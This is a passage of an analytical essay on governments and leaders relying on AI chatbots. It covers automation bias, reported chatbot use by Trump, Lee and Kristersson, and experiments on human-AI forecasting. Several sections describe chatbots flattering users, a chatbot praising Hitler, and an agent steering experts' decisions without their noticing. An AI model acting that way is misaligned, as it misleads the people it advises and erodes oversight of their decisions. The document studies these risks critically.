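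People also over-rely on machines when they have plenty of time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 managers of local Post Office branches in Britain. Those responsible accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, which meant believing that hundreds of branch managers had turned to theft and fraud. Ministers and central bankers usually have days or weeks to make a decision, so their situation may be closer to the Post Office's than to a missile crew's.

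Holding people accountable for their accuracy seems to reduce over-reliance. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a follow-up to their flight experiment, in which participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The task had a known right answer, but decisions about war or interest rates seldom do, so leaders are more likely to be held accountable for following the proper procedure. If that procedure tells officials to use a machine, they have less reason to question its advice.

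After the Vincennes disaster, General Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude without checking it. Admiral Crowe thought the mistake did not warrant censure, and the defence secretary ordered the letter withdrawn. Withdrawing it may have been fair to an officer who had only seconds to decide, but it left nobody on the ship accountable for the missing check.

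Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. A president who mobilises on a false alarm can therefore expect harsher criticism than one who does nothing because the warning system missed a real threat, although more people may die in the second case.

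## Heads of government who consult chatbots directly

Heads of government usually get a machine's output through staff, as the captain of the Vincennes got his data through operators and officers. At least three leaders, however, have put questions to a commercial chatbot themselves.

### Trump, Lee and Kristersson

*Time* reported on 1 October 2026 that President Trump spent hours asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy when Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026) quotes the *Time* passage.

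The account of the conversation comes from one unnamed official who was present (Cortellessa, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, 2026). Other unnamed officials described Trump's opinion of Grok. *Time* included no response from the White House, Musk or his company xAI about the exchange (Bot Mutiny, *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports*, 2026). No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation (The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, 2026). Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked the question. In September 2026 he told reporters that he used AI, but when they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

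South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published a response from Google's Gemini that supported his position in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Opposition politicians criticised him for relying on a chatbot in a constitutional matter. His office replied that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

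Na Kyung-won, an opposition member of parliament, said that she had also consulted Gemini and received a warning that justifying the agency chiefs' attendance by the president's supervisory authority could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable answer. She may be right, but chance could also explain the difference, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Putting each politician's question to Gemini 20 times would help separate the two explanations. In any case, whether an arrangement threatens an agency's neutrality is a matter of judgement, which makes the office's talk of legal facts less convincing.

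Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He might ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said that Kristersson did not enter security-sensitive information and used the answers only as a rough guide.

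### Why one right answer proves little

Grok's answer about Venezuela seemed to come true, which is presumably why it impressed Trump. But an adviser who merely wanted to please him would probably have given the same answer. Suppose that a reliable adviser would predict celebrations 90% of the time in such a case, and an agreeable one 70% of the time. The prediction then favours reliability by only

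0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.3 to 1

Someone who started with even odds that Grok was reliable should now put the chance at 56%. The table compares this with the result for other evidence the leader might have, using the same starting odds and treating the answers as independent.

| What the leader has seen | Reliable adviser | Agreeable adviser | Odds for reliability | Chance that the adviser is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
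| One correct answer that the leader wanted | 90% | 70% | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| Ten such answers | 35% | 3% | 12 to 1 | 93% |
| One correct answer that the leader did not want | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

One correct but unwelcome answer is better evidence than five correct and welcome ones, which would give odds of about 3.5 to 1. A leader testing a chatbot should therefore ask about matters where the truth is likely to be disappointing, without revealing which answer would please them.

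How much of the prediction came true is also debatable. *Time* wrote that celebrations broke out in the streets. In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) mention celebrations by Venezuelan exiles in the United States, whose views may differ from those of people still living under the government. A president deciding on a raid also needs to know much more than whether people will celebrate, such as whether the army will fight and who will govern afterwards.

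### What a leader loses by bypassing staff

A staff paper on the same question would normally list its sources, such as polls, diplomats' contacts and intercepted calls, so the reader could see, for example, that the polls were a year old. A chatbot may also list sources, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson warns in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) that there is no reason to believe its answer came from them. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor at least works from an approved set of sources, while a leader using a commercial chatbot may not know what its answer is based on.

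Staff can also disagree with one another, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did with other agencies over Iraq's nuclear programme. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and its user has to think to ask for objections. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* makes the similar point that when officials ask a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area, its output determines what they see.

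Experienced officials remember predictions that went wrong. Days before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney said that American troops would be "greeted as liberators". Some Iraqis celebrated when Baghdad fell, but years of insurgency followed. An adviser who had worked on Iraq might have told Trump that cheering crowds are a poor guide to what happens next. A language model's training data includes the same history, but its answer to a question about how people will react may not draw on it.

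Someone is accountable for a staff paper. After the Iraq intelligence failure, investigators could ask the analysts why they had believed a fabricator. A chatbot faces no professional consequences for bad advice, and its developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. Bryson argues that the more important a leader's decisions are, the more the leader needs to be part of a network that holds that power to account. When a leader consults a chatbot privately, part of the decision happens outside that network.

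### Why chatbots tend to agree with their users

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, comes partly from the way developers train a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r:

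P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher, and the model learns to agree.

A slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical account, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (55/45)^(1/β), where β is a setting that holds the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model used to give each answer half the time, then

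(55/45)^10 ≈ 7.4, so the model now agrees 7.4/8.4 ≈ 88% of the time

Real training is more complicated, and developers can counter flattery by rewarding justified disagreement. But the problem still occurs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered users. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings.

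Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on how researchers define it. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right, but in about 15% of all cases they changed from right to wrong. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than people did, and that participants trusted the flattering models more. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5% for an earlier model.

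These tests did not involve heads of government, who may be a special case. Most users have to reveal their opinion before a model can agree with it, but a president's opinions appear in thousands of news articles in the model's training data. If the chatbot has any sign of who is asking, even a neutrally worded question might get a flattering answer.

### A model that rejected a failing plan 500 times

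Chatbots don't always agree with the person in charge. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini acted as a consultant to a company's financial vice-president, who had invested $10 million in one of two divisions. Five years later he asked for advice on investing another $20 million. In the 500 trials where the division he had chosen was failing and he planned to put more money into it, the model never supported him.

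This is good evidence that a language model won't always endorse what a superior proposes. But the model received the division's poor results, along with instructions stating that senior management was worried and watching closely. A leader's question about a foreign population comes with no such figures.

The other results make it harder to credit the model with sound judgement. It supported the vice-president's proposal to move money out of the failing division in only 63 of 500 trials (12.6%), but supported moving money out of a division that was doing well in 86% of trials. Barkett and colleagues also describe these percentages as support for continued investment in the original division, so their meaning is uncertain when the proposal was to move the money, though this ambiguity does not affect the result of zero.

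The set-up also mattered a great deal. Two copies of the model, one playing the vice-president and the other an assistant, put more money into the failing division in 46.2% of cases after exchanging three rounds of messages. Two copies acting as equals did so in 99.2%. No person took part in these conversations, but they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot that resists a bad idea in its first answer will keep resisting it through hours of conversation.

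### The case for asking directly

A leader who relies only on staff depends on what the staff choose to pass on. A defence ministry that wants a new aircraft may present three options that all require it, and a chatbot can suggest a fourth that does not in a minute. It can also explain a technical term that a minister is embarrassed to ask about, or list what would have to be true for an adviser's claim to hold, which the leader can then raise with the adviser.

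Hiring better staff does not entirely solve the problem. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that leaders often face a trade-off between more frequent and more informative advice, so they may sometimes prefer a less competent adviser. An outside source of questions could be useful even to a leader with excellent officials.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argues that AI systems can challenge leaders' assumptions in a crisis if people use them effectively, but might also worsen groupthink. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, is more worried about the second possibility. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026), an essay for *Time*, she warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis".

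Human advisers flatter leaders too, but a president knows that an aide wants a promotion and can discount the aide's praise. A chatbot has no obvious career to protect, so its agreement can look like independent confirmation. If a president believes a raid will be popular and a chatbot agrees, the president may count its answer as a second opinion when it only echoes the president's own.

The wording of a leader's question strongly affects the answer. "Will Venezuelans welcome this?" invites agreement, while "What are the best reasons to expect resistance, and what is the evidence for each?" gets an answer that staff can check. A leader looking for support can word the question to get it, perhaps without noticing. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite is therefore sensible, provided that he takes the answers seriously.

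Bryson suggests asking several independent models, preferably from different countries, as one would ask people from different backgrounds. This would expose some of the chance variation that may have affected Lee and Na. It is a weaker safeguard against mistakes that models share, which are common even among models from different companies.

### The chatbot's owner

House Judiciary Democrats object in particular to Trump's reported use of Grok, a chatbot that Musk controls. They write in their letter that Musk had Grok altered to prevent "politically correct" responses, and that in July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler. They also mention Musk's business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's government. But nobody has produced evidence that Musk influenced the answer about Venezuela. If his interests in China had shaped it, one might expect Grok to have discouraged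 the capture of a Chinese ally rather than predicted celebrations.

A chatbot's slight bias towards one of two defensible answers would be much harder to spot than the Hitler remarks. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this kind of bias in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what. The specialists analysed data with an AI agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know it had been assigned a preference.

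Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The lean assigned for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the leans together predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

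The participants were experts working in their own field. A head of government usually knows less about Venezuela than they knew about statistics, and so might be easier to sway. But a leader also arrives with stronger opinions and doesn't have to work through the analysis with the chatbot. The experiment also shows that an honest argument for one of two reasonable options can be enough to influence a decision.

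The more of a government's information passes through one model, the more the choices of the model's owner matter. Even a well-meaning owner could gain influence this way. An article in Lawfare predicts that presidents will inevitably have an AI decision-making tool inside the Oval Office, and warns that it could greatly concentrate presidential power. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* recounts OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's worry that models could "accidentally take over the world" because people in authority came to rely on them so heavily.

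A leader's questions can also be valuable to whoever sees them. Asking how a population would react to its president's capture suggests that a capture is under consideration. According to the letter, a US soldier used classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, and the Justice Department charged him in April 2026. Trump's question would have given an outsider who saw it a useful hint about the same operation. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI or elsewhere misused the question.

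### Who keeps the conversations

The letter, dated 28 October 2026, came from Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees. They told Trump that he must preserve every prompt he and his staff had submitted to chatbots in their official duties, along with the answers. They also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Wilkinson (2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*) reports that the briefing would cover how long the White House keeps the conversations, its contracts with suppliers, who can see the data and any past incidents that raised concerns.

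Raskin and Garcia rely on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. The act covers documentary material that the president or his advisers create or receive while carrying out official duties. A typed question about capturing a foreign leader fits that description well, while questions about Trump's legacy fit it less clearly. A spoken question may leave no record unless the software transcribes it.

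An unnamed official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, but the White House and its critics disagree about what the law requires. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that Trump may keep presidential records, and a White House memorandum followed the next day. Bruggeman and Charalambous (2026), in *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy*, report that 13 senators feared the new policy would let the administration destroy important records unlawfully. One of them, Schiff (2026), published their letter, in which they insist that the Presidential Records Act remains binding. By August the dispute was in court, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026). The official could therefore be sincere even if the administration is not preserving the conversations that Raskin and Garcia want.

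Federal agencies have clearer instructions. The National Archives tells them to record their use of AI and its results if they rely on it to make decisions or conduct official business. However, Wilkinson notes that each agency decides when personal convenience becomes official use. An official who asks a chatbot for background before a meeting could reasonably classify the conversation as personal or official.

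The full conversation between Trump and Grok would show how Trump worded his question, whether he had already said what he wanted to do, and whether Grok mentioned any risks, none of which is clear from *Time*'s account. To learn what Trump believed beforehand and how much the answer mattered to him, investigators would also need the staff's advice from the same weeks and testimony from the people who planned the raid.

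## Whether people with AI judge better than people or AI alone

How much a leader gains from a chatbot's advice depends on how well the leader would have judged without it. Governments seldom track how accurate their officials' judgements are, so the largest body of evidence comes from surveys. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials through four military colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made more than 63,000 estimates.

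### Officials without AI

The officials were far too confident. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those to which they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better), worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

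Their errors leaned towards false positives, meaning they believed false claims. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. A minister who asks only whether a neighbour is preparing to attack may therefore get a higher estimate than one who asks staff to divide 100% among an attack, an exercise and a bluff.

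About two minutes of training improved officials' estimates. A randomly chosen group first read how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme estimates. But the trained officials would still have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

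These are first intuitions, formed without staff work. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Staff work may remove the overconfidence, or the Canadian office may have been unusually cautious. Intuition still matters when time is short or leaders skip the analysis. Friedman's example is the Bush administration's assumption that US forces could easily stabilise Iraq.

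Overconfidence also affects how an official should respond to an AI that disagrees. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a neighbour won't attack, and an AI that is right 80% of the time predicts that it will. If the two judgements are independent and both outcomes seemed equally likely at the start, the odds that the official is right are

(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.80 / 0.20) = 9 / 4 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%

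The official should therefore keep the original answer. But if this official is right only 57% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, the odds that the original answer is right are 1.33 / 4, or a 25% chance, and the official should switch.

### How two judgements combine

To estimate how much a person and an AI could gain by working together, suppose the person answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 80 of them correctly, and their errors are independent.

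| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 48 | 12 |
| **Person wrong** | 32 | 8 |

They disagree on 44 questions, and the AI is right on 32 of these. Suppose that after seeing the AI's answers, the person switches in half of those 32 cases, and also switches wrongly in a fifth of the other 12. The person's new score is

48 + 16 + 9.6 = 73.6

The advice raised the person's score from 60 to 73.6, but someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80. Someone who could always tell whether their own answer or the AI's was right would have scored 92, missing only the eight questions that both got wrong.

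To beat the AI, a person has to correct more errors than they introduce. Someone who rejects 80% of the 12 bad recommendations here corrects 9.6 errors, so they must reject fewer than 9.6 of the 32 good recommendations, which means accepting more than 70% of them. Even someone who rejected all the bad advice would have to accept more than 62.5% of the good advice.

The more questions the person and the AI both get wrong, the lower the highest accuracy they can reach together. The next table leaves their individual accuracy and the person's switching habits unchanged, but increases the number of questions they both get wrong.

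| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Person with AI | Always following the AI | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 12 | 73.6 | 80 | 92 |
| 14 | 26 | 6 | 71.8 | 80 | 86 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

In the last row, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so overruling it can only do harm. An official who reads the same reports as the model may be close to this position, but one who has spent hours with the other side's president may know something that isn't in the model's data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly says that a weak forecaster whose errors differ from those of the rest of the group can add more than a strong one who repeats what the others already know.

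One way to use such differences is to have a person and an AI answer separately, as in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. In the example above, with a second person who is also right 60% of the time, this rule would be right 74.4% of the time. That beats a majority vote of three such people (64.8%) but not the AI. If people were right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the rule would be right 80.5% of the time, beating both the AI and the three people (78.4%). The method therefore works best when the AI is only slightly better than the people, and when their errors differ.

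Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasts. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

### What hundreds of experiments found

In most experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, much like the person in the example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, such as language models. Both use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of results within a group.

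| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI. The update also relied on AI agents to find and read the papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the update agrees with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

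Two experiments with the same design show why results vary. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. If the AI's errors were independent of people's, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. So the people identifying birds got more than half of the possible gain over working alone, but those judging reviews would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

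Their 2024 analysis supports this. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone where people were the stronger (+0.46), but fell short of AI alone where the AI was stronger (−0.54). The update, however, found a wide gain over people alone only where the AI was stronger. The earlier gain where people were stronger now looks less secure, because in those cases beating people alone is the same as beating both.

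Tasks where people are stronger are also becoming rarer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that AI outscored people by an average of 19 percentage points across its datasets. On 122 questions where confidence was low, the best form of assistance raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%.

### Forecasting with a chatbot's help

Forecasting experiments are closer to the work of governments. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Some had a version of GPT-4 told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot told not to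 give forecasts.

People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad one made errors 28% smaller. Excluding a question about Bitcoin changed the reductions to 41% and 29%, the order one would expect, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

The experiment was not designed to show why a chatbot that gave bad advice would help. When the researchers asked this chatbot directly about the refugees, it gave a figure nearly six times too high. Yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group, so they can't all have copied its answer. Perhaps the conversation made them think harder, or they used the chatbot for facts and ignored its forecasts. The experiment also compared a strong chatbot with a weak one rather than with none, so it doesn't measure the full effect of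 adding AI.

Schoenegger and colleagues also worried that people who consult the same model would make similar mistakes, which would make the average of their forecasts less accurate. Their data did not consistently show this. The risk may be greater in a government where every ministry uses the same system daily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls shared use of one model a new form of social influence, because many people privately consult the same authoritative source and may not realise that others do too.

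A smaller and more recent experiment, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), found large differences between users. People in Berkeley forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The table gives Brier scores.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
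| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who questioned the model and reasoned alongside it | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone (average) | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than the people without it, but this average combines three very different results. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that these users looked to the model to confirm their guesses, not to test them. If the result holds up, it should worry any minister who decides first and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion. Forming a view before seeing the advice isn't necessarily the problem, since Berger and colleagues' method depends on it.

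The evidence is thin, though. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, according to how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members each. The most successful users were also more curious and intellectually humble. Among the people without AI, those with more of these traits also forecast better, so the top nine might have done well without it.

A person has less to add on short questions, where the best AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict how business ventures would do. No combination of one person's predictions with one model's, even the best of each, improved on the best model alone. However, the study combined the predictions afterwards, so people could not discuss the cases with the models.

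### Executives and financial analysts

Seniority doesn't necessarily make people better at using chatbots. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) ran an experiment for *Harvard Business Review* with about 300 managers and executives, which Çelebi (2025) describes in the Dataconomy article *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and forecast its price a month later. Some then talked to one another while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate.

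All the forecasts were about one share price on one date, so in a sense the experiment has only one result. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. The evidence on overconfidence is better because it doesn't depend on what the price did. Executives were more likely to give forecasts with decimals after using ChatGPT, as if they could predict the price to the cent, and less likely to after talking to peers. A leader choosing between consulting a chatbot and talking to sceptical colleagues should give this some weight, although newer models might behave differently.

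Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts doing their ordinary work. They used nearly 47,000 observations from before and after the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform in December 2023, comparing reports that cited FactSet with reports that cited other suppliers. With the assistant available, reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and came out sooner after companies announced their earnings. But the analysts' profit forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'.

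The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, had small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model given the same information did not get worse, which suggests that the information was good but the analysts had too little time to digest it. Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used the assistant, so the link to AI is indirect. If they are right, using AI could lead a minister's overworked private office to produce fuller briefings but make poorer judgements.

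### Trials with soldiers and military planners

In one of the few randomised trials on an intelligence task, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, 2025) gave 29 soldiers from the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 poison-gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. All had the same 50 news articles. Fourteen had AI search, summaries and labels for names and places, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

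The soldiers with AI did better overall, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experienced analysts. The gains were clearest on short factual questions, such as how many people the gas had injured. There was no significant difference on questions that required an argument, but the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used the answers of seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average, as its standard of correctness, so it measured agreement with experts rather than with the truth about the attack.

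The trial included two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. The AI search answered both incorrectly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. A commander who asks for evidence of something that didn't happen might therefore be given a passage that seems to support it.

The US Air Force has tested AI on planning in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was as accurate as the people. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general told reporters some of the AI's plans would not work. The errors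 were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true if the people's plans also had faults. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment the best AI tool's plans were 97% viable, compared with 48% for plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes. The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their usual training, and one participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had also carefully prepared the briefing data for its software.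 Staff working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48%.

The 97% figure is for plans taken straight from the software. Judging a decision-support system also requires the figure for plans that officers chose or corrected after seeing the software's suggestions. That figure could be lower than 97% if officers behave like the person in the 100-question example. No comparable trial with diplomats or ministers seems to have been published.

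### Whether people lose their skills

A person who uses AI every day may become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

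The review found no other study that directly measured such a loss among doctors. This study did not assign procedures at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Still, the doctors were experienced and the change came within months, so it is worth looking for the same effect elsewhere.

Randomised trials on other tasks support the same conclusion. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse afterwards. Weaker puzzle-solvers may have been the ones who asked, but the result suggests that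 people who keep thinking for themselves lose less skill. These experiments were short, so they are better evidence about effort and learning than about the decay of a skill built up over 20 years.

AI may pose a greater risk to future senior officials than to today's, who learned their trade before these tools existed. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to judge evidence, but it does not measure this effect. An agency could measure it by having junior analysts write some assessments without AI each year and comparing them with earlier groups' work.

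If people lost skill, they would also be less accurate when working with AI. If the person in the earlier example got 50 questions right instead of 60, the combined score would fall from 73.6 to 68 with the same switching habits. The person would also be less likely to notice if the AI got worse.

### Choices that nobody can score

Nearly all of these experiments used questions whose answers researchers could check against an outcome or an agreed solution. They are fairly good evidence that AI helps people answer such questions, and that people with AI often do worse than AI alone. A decision to go to war also depends on forecasts, but it includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking.

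Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a government will mobilise if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. If AI lowers the government's estimate from 30% to a more accurate 15%, the decision stays the same. If AI raises the estimate from 38% to 42%, the government mobilises, although the forecast has hardly changed. The threshold matters as much as the forecast. It depends on how the government weighs being unprepared for an attack against provoking the other side unnecessarily, so a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts, can't show whether 40% was the right threshold.

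AI may be more useful for drafting options than for choosing between them. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a list (−0.27), but somewhat better than either alone when creating something (+0.19). The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Most laboratory tasks are also more like choosing between two answers than like drafting a diplomatic proposal.

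For strategic choices, researchers may have to judge the process instead of the outcome. They could give AI to some staff teams but not others, set them all the same invented crisis, and ask reviewers who don't know which teams had AI to look for factual errors, missing options and untested assumptions. The Air Force's experiments are moving towards such problems. Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that future rounds will ask for decisions "when there is no perfect answer", but the article gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe a scoring method.

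However, good process is an imperfect substitute for good outcomes. After the AI assistant arrived, the financial analysts' reports improved on measures a reviewer might naturally use, such as the number of sources, topics and methods, but their forecasts got worse. Fluent writing can also mislead reviewers. A better test of a strategy paper would be to plant a false assumption in the material each team receives and count how many teams find it.

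## Rules, training and procedures meant to prevent over-reliance

Few agencies are known to have tested their safeguards by planting a mistake and counting how many people find it, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that tests of the AI models alone reveal little about how people treat a system's output when they are under stress, short of time and answerable to a superior.

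### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

In one procedure, an official reads the evidence and writes down an answer with a probability before seeing the AI's output, so the AI's figure cannot be the starting point for the official's own. The written answer also shows later whether the AI's advice changed the official's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

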